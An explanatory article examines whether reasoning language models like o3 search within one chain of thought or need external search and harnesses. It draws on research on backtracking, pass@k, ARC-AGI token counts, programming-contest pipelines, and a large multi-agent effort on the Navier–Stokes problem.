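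Training also handicapped the backtracking model on CountDown, because it learned to copy a mediocre search program and to write out every step. When the researchers removed one step from each transcript, the model roughly caught up with the direct model. They then trained the original backtracking model further with RL on the same problems, which let it improve on the search it had copied. It solved nearly 70% of the test set, while the search program had solved only 57% of its problems.

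That result is weaker evidence against explicit search in general. A computer can try all 1,152 CountDown paths almost instantly, and it would never miss a solution. The models were also small, with 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku, and answers to both games are easy to check. Qin and colleagues have good evidence that the better method depends on the task, but not about which tasks favor which method for a model like o3.

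Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier put a tree search around a language model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on games written as text. Without search, it played chess at an estimated Elo of 2923. An external MCTS program with 2,000 rounds per move raised that to 3209. Between 100 and 2,000 rounds, each doubling added about 50 points on average, less than half of Brown's rule of thumb for Go.

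The same team also trained the model to write a small search tree in its own output, without an outside program. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it had more tokens for search. In one position, the model initially rated a weaker move higher, then found the only winning move by looking one step further. So a transformer can carry out an orderly tree search in text, but the team had taught this one exactly which kind of tree to write, using evaluations from a strong chess program. Both methods worked in chess, but the team didn't give them equal compute, so the results don't establish which is better.

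### Wandering instead of searching

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that models like o3, which weren't trained to write orderly search trees, search in a disorganised way. They gave six reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, tasks with a known set of states and a strict format for each step, so that a program could check the reasoning.

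Researchers found models that skipped parts of the search space, returned to the wrong point or forgot what they had tried. Asked to make 24 from 2, 8, 12 and 13, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly computed 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before finding a solution. QwQ-32B, an open model, repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. When asked to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, all six models found a smaller share as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models declined sooner.

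Lu and colleagues offer a formula for why such flaws can go unnoticed. Suppose a model explores a binary tree of depth d with m solutions, and at each branching it has a probability p of overlooking one of the two branches. Its chance of finding a solution is

1 − (1 − (1 − p)^(d−1))^m

With p at 10% and ten solutions, the model succeeds almost always at depth 5, about 77% of the time at depth 20, and only about 6% of the time at depth 50. On a benchmark of shallow problems, it would look like a perfect searcher. The formula assumes that omissions are independent and permanent, but a real model may return to a branch it missed.

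The best reply to Lu and colleagues is that few problems require listing every possibility. A mathematician looking for a proof doesn't work through every possible one, and skipping hopeless branches makes search practical. When full coverage does matter, as in listing orderings, a model like o3 can write a search script in Python, but this means explicit search is sometimes the right tool. The six models also date from early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

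Coverage is also a problem outside artificial tasks. DeepSeek found that R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems with one chain, but 90.0% when a problem counted as solved if at least one of 64 chains was correct. A single chain therefore sometimes missed an answer that the same model could find on another attempt. DeepSeek also reports that long chains sometimes get trapped in faulty logic.

One possible remedy is to make the chain more like a tree. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, trained a model on complete search trees, including failed branches, with markers where the text divides. The model can then expand selected branches within one generation, without carrying irrelevant branches along. They report that this is more efficient than external search, which calls the model separately for each branch. The search stays inside the model, but the reasoning is no longer a single line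 of text.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

RL may raise a model's scores by teaching it to solve new problems, or only by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) recounts an influential 2025 finding that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when each gets hundreds of attempts per problem. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the open model Qwen3-14B's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right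 only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews research reporting that base models already backtrack and check their work.

Pass@k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability, however, because a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The length of training matters too. When the researchers who ran the 29-problem test restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and trained for 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

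*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL gives a model new abilities by strengthening simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions that the base model didn't produce. Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. Each skill has only become more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

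*What Outcome RL Buys* tries to separate the effects by counting a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts at a problem and got all of them wrong. This test is lenient about what counts as new, since a base model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would usually fail all eight. Even so, the gains came mostly from finishing within the token limit and from greater reliability, and rarely from solving new problems. The evidence therefore suggests that typical RL runs mainly improve reliability, though longer runs may also produce new combinations of skills.

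This doesn't by itself favour explicit search over a chain. In Go, MCTS can try a legal move that the network rates poorly, but a search program that gets its steps from a language model can explore only the steps the model generates. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that training on the output of a stronger model does expand pass@k, because it adds outside knowledge.

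The fall in pass@64 also matters in practice, because programs that sample many answers and pick the best depend on those answers being different, and RL can make them more alike. After RL, the direct model in Qin and colleagues' experiments solved just over 40% of CountDown problems in one attempt, but further attempts added little. The backtracking model kept improving as it wrote longer chains.

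## Sampling, ranking and teams of agents around the model

Developers can get more out of a model than one chain of thought by adding a harness, also called a scaffold. This is program code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools or selects among its outputs. Four arrangements are common:

- Majority vote: the harness asks the same question many times and takes the most common final answer.
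- Ranking: a trained scorer rates the finished answers, and the harness keeps the best.
- Tree search over partial answers: the harness scores unfinished lines of reasoning and has the model continue the promising ones, as Tree of Thoughts does.
- Teams of agents: many copies of a model, usually with tools, divide the work and exchange messages.

Under a narrow definition, these methods count as explicit search only if the program uses its scores to steer what the model generates next. A broader definition also includes programs that only use scores to choose among finished answers.

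| Arrangement | Explicit search, narrow reading | Explicit search, broad reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | No | Yes, if agreement counts as a score |
| Ranking | No | Yes |
| Tree search over partial answers | Yes | Yes |
| Team of agents | Only if a program redirects agents according to their results | Yes, if a program compares their results and picks one |

Brown's own definition, any way of using more computation to get better performance, covers all four, and a longer chain of thought as well.

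### Three scores for o1 on one exam

OpenAI reported in its launch post that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME (11.1 of 15 problems) with one sample per problem. A vote among 64 samples raised the score to 83% (12.5 problems), and ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scorer raised it to 93% (13.9 problems).

Voting works when a model's wrong answers differ from each other. A right answer that appears in 40% of the samples wins if the rest are scattered over many wrong answers, but it loses if half the samples make the same mistake, however many samples the harness draws. A good scorer can do better because it can pick out a right answer that appears in only ten of 1,000 samples. But OpenAI's last step changed both the method and the number of samples, and the post doesn't give a score for a vote among 1,000, so it's unclear how much the scorer contributed.

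The same post shows that sampling couldn't replace the trained chain of thought. GPT-4o scored 13.4% on the AIME with a vote among 64 sampled answers, far below a single attempt by o1. Voting barely helped o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, raising its score from 77.3% to 78.0%. Its biology score fell slightly. Presumably o1 tended to repeat the same mistakes there.

### From hand-built selection to o3

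The best evidence that training can replace a harness comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It compares two systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a six-problem contest for school students. Each problem has several separately scored subtasks, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep the best result on each subtask.

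OpenAI entered the live contest with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training on programming. Its harness worked as follows:

1. It split each problem into its subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each one.
2. It had the model write 256 random test inputs per subtask, along with programs to check that the inputs were valid.
3. It ran the sampled programs on these inputs and grouped those whose outputs all matched, since they probably solved the problem in the same way.
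4. It scored each program using a learned scorer, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the contest's public tests. A group's score was the average for its members, minus a penalty for each earlier submission from that group.
5. It submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

This is ranking by rules that people designed for one contest, with penalties that OpenAI tuned on problems from earlier years. The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model had therefore written programs good enough for gold, and the difficulty was selecting them.

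OpenAI later ran a version of o3 on the same problems without subtask prompts, groups or a learned scorer, and it scored 395.64 under the 50-submission limit. o3 had also learned to check solutions that were hard to verify, often by writing a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust and comparing the two programs' outputs on small inputs. This check does part of the job of o1-ioi's generated tests, but o3 decides when to use it. OpenAI concluded that such habits had "eliminated the need" for the hand-built pipeline.

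o3 still used a harness, which drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. This rule requires no knowledge of programming, so it is much more general than o1-ioi's, but it still selects among finished answers. OpenAI didn't report what o3 would have scored with a single submission or with 50 random ones. o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi. The result shows that a better-trained model with a simple rule beat a weaker model with an elaborate one. Measuring how much the elaborate rule still helps would require applying it to o3's samples.

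On Codeforces, a programming contest site, o1-ioi had a rating of 1,807 without its selection strategy. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2,092, and the full strategy raised it to 2,214. These results suggest that about 70% of the gain came from one simple check, which a model that can run code can do for itself. An early version of o3 reached 2,724.

Hand-built selection is still useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) grouped programs by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn, much as o1-ioi had. With this method, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI.

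### Chollet's reading of o3

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made the best-known argument that o3 uses search. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and what they turn into, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on one set of these puzzles, where GPT-4o had scored 5%. With about 170 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5%.

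In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet described a chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language. He speculated that o3 searches the space of such programs, perhaps in a way similar to AlphaZero's MCTS and presumably guided by an evaluator model. His reason was that a single task could take tens of millions of tokens, which he attributed to a search exploring an enormous number of paths.

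The table in the same post supports a simpler explanation. ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 tasks with 6 samples each, then with 1,024 samples each. Dividing the total tokens by the number of samples gives:

- 6 samples: 33.5 million / (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 tokens per sample
- 1,024 samples: 5.7 billion / (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 tokens per sample

The samples were the same length in both runs. The tens of millions of tokens came from 1,024 attempts per task, each long but short enough to be a single chain. Independent attempts followed by a vote would produce this pattern. A tree search that used a fixed number of tokens per sample could also produce it, so the pattern weakens Chollet's argument without disproving his conclusion.

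Other numbers in the table are harder to interpret. On a separate set of 400 public tasks, the same division gives about 46,000 tokens per sample in the small run and 23,000 in the large one, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. The 6-sample run on the first set took 1.3 minutes per task. If each sample was one chain, o3 was generating more than 700 tokens per second, which is very fast for a large model. Either parallel branches within each sample or averaging the time over tasks that ran simultaneously could explain that speed, but ARC Prize doesn't say in its post how it measured the time.

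ARC Prize later moved towards the sampling explanation. In *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, it said it had been told to set a "sample" parameter for the preview, separate from the reasoning-effort setting. It gave this as an example of running chains in parallel and combining them by vote or consensus.

*Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post whose author had evidently seen o3's reasoning, reports that within one attempt o3 proposed a rule, tested it "in it's own thoughts" and repeated this until something worked, sometimes considering whether to give up and guess. This is implicit search, and Chollet's phrase "program search" fits it well if the search takes place within the chain. Search within the chain would also explain why one attempt needed 55,000 tokens.

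Chollet's more recent account is closer to this. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) still treat a chain of thought as a program in natural language, but they attribute the benefit of longer chains to extra rounds of exploration and checking. They quote models stopping partway through to re-examine a solution. They also track "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve a candidate solution, and they include loops within a model's reasoning as well as loops in outside code.

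ARC Prize also warns against applying the preview's results to the o3 that OpenAI sold. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model with less test-time compute. The released model scored 53% at medium effort, which ARC Prize thought was too high for ordinary chain-of-thought methods to explain easily. ARC Prize called its own guess about better sampling "speculative".

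### Parallel models and later contests

OpenAI also sold extra computation through "pro" versions of its models. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* explains that o1 pro mode, like the ARC result, relied on generating answers in parallel, and stresses that this doesn't require tree search. More computation didn't always help. In ARC Prize's June 2025 results, o3-pro scored 59.3% on the original puzzles at $4.16 per task, while the ordinary o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50.

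In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes that neither system used tools, so neither model could have written and run a search program during the contest. The developers could still have sampled many answers.

OpenAI gave more detail about its result at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) that September, where its system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, whom Willison quotes, said there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". He also said that OpenAI had used an ensemble in which GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions.

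The word "bespoke" matters in Rohaninejad's statement because OpenAI had dropped the contest-specific rules of o1-ioi but still generated several candidates and selected among them. It now used a model to judge the candidates, where a year earlier it had used hand-written rules. This is still search in the broad sense, though less of it is programmed.

OpenAI's system also won an exhibition match against the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2026. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to increase test-time compute. The system solved three problems quickly, but one of the two hardest took about three hours and the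 other took longer. Almost two years after o1, OpenAI still wanted a harness for its hardest contests, but Minaiev didn't say what this one did, so we can't tell from the win how much it contributed.

### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI went much further in September 2026, when its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They proved that, under a smooth outside force, the equations describing fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

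OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

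After that success, staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof, with around 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

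The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. One chain of thought running at 100 tokens per second would need about 41 years to write that much. Brown had described this limit to Latent Space in June 2025, saying that a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to test. Parallel agents avoid part of the delay, but executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

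The project resembles explicit search on a very large scale because it shifted effort towards whatever looked promising, as MCTS does. But in OpenAI's account, people made the main decisions about where to send agents, with no fixed scoring rule. Within the groups, the agents coordinated their own work. The project therefore isn't tree search in the AlphaGo sense, and it doesn't contradict what OpenAI said about o1. It is strong evidence against the idea that a single chain of thought is enough for the hardest problems, although OpenAI didn't report how far one agent would have got alone.

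### Brown on harnesses

Brown told Latent Space that "the ideal harness is no harness". His main example was the elaborate scaffolding that developers had built to make GPT-4o reason by calling it many times. Once reasoning models arrived, he said, asking them the same question without scaffolding often produced a better answer. He expected the scaffolds around reasoning models to become unnecessary too, and advised developers not to spend six months on something that might be obsolete in six months.

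He accepted the use of tools. In chess, for example, he was happy for a model to have one that checks whether a move is legal, as long as the model decides when to use it. But he objected to a harness that lets the model take back an illegal move, because a robot that has broken something can't undo it.

At the same time, Brown was working on multi-agent systems at OpenAI and on getting models to think for hours or days. He compared current AI systems to cavemen. He thought humans with the same anatomy went on to build semiconductors because billions of them cooperated and competed over thousands of years, and that large numbers of AIs might make similar progress. These views are compatible if the agents learn to cooperate. Brown criticised much earlier multi-agent work as "very heuristic", meaning it relied on rules people had written. The Navier–Stokes project was on the scale he hoped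 for, but staff still did much of the organising.

Harnesses have also remained useful longer than his remark might suggest. Chollet and colleagues verified a harness from the company Poetiq that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. The harnesses they had seen were specific to one domain, but they expected AI companies to build more general versions into their services. Users would then see a single model even if a program was still choosing among its answers.

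By 2026 Brown thought evaluators had to account for scaffolds. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he said it was "kind of silly" to give a model one score per benchmark. o1's AIME results illustrate his point, with scores of 74%, 83% and 93%. He gave an invited talk on the subject, *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (Brown, 2026), at a workshop on 26 April. The abstract of his similarly titled talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, lists longer chains of thought, scaffolds and multi-agent methods as ways to improve performance. It proposes plotting performance against compute, including in safety tests. A developer might judge a model safe after spending $10 on each test, while a user could spend $1,000 linking many queries together and get much better performance.

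### Google DeepMind's case for search

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has long favoured adding planning to language models. In a February 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that large models can supply knowledge of the world, which a planning method like AlphaZero's can use to work towards a goal. He also argued that a better model needs less search. The chess computer Deep Blue examined millions of positions for each decision and AlphaGo tens of thousands, while a human grandmaster considers perhaps a few hundred.

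Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses tree search over partial answers. A trained network proposes the next step of a proof in Lean, a search program selects which unfinished proofs to extend, and Lean rejects any invalid step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal result, though some solutions took up to three days.

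Unlike ordinary text, Lean makes clear what counts as a step and when a proof is finished, but someone must first translate the problem into Lean. A year later Google reached gold with a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language, so even Google's best olympiad result no longer depended on a formal proof search.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses explicit search to improve computer programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and an outside program keeps the better ones as starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. This is explicit search even on the narrow reading, because the scores determine which programs the models work on next. The approach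 only works where an automatic test can measure progress.

Chollet wants to go further in this direction. According to The Decoder, he plans to have a neural network suggest promising pieces of code from a growing library and a symbolic search assemble them into a program for each new task. Running such a program on a puzzle's examples shows whether its rule fits them, whereas a model that checks a rule only in its chain of thought can make a mistake and accept a wrong one.
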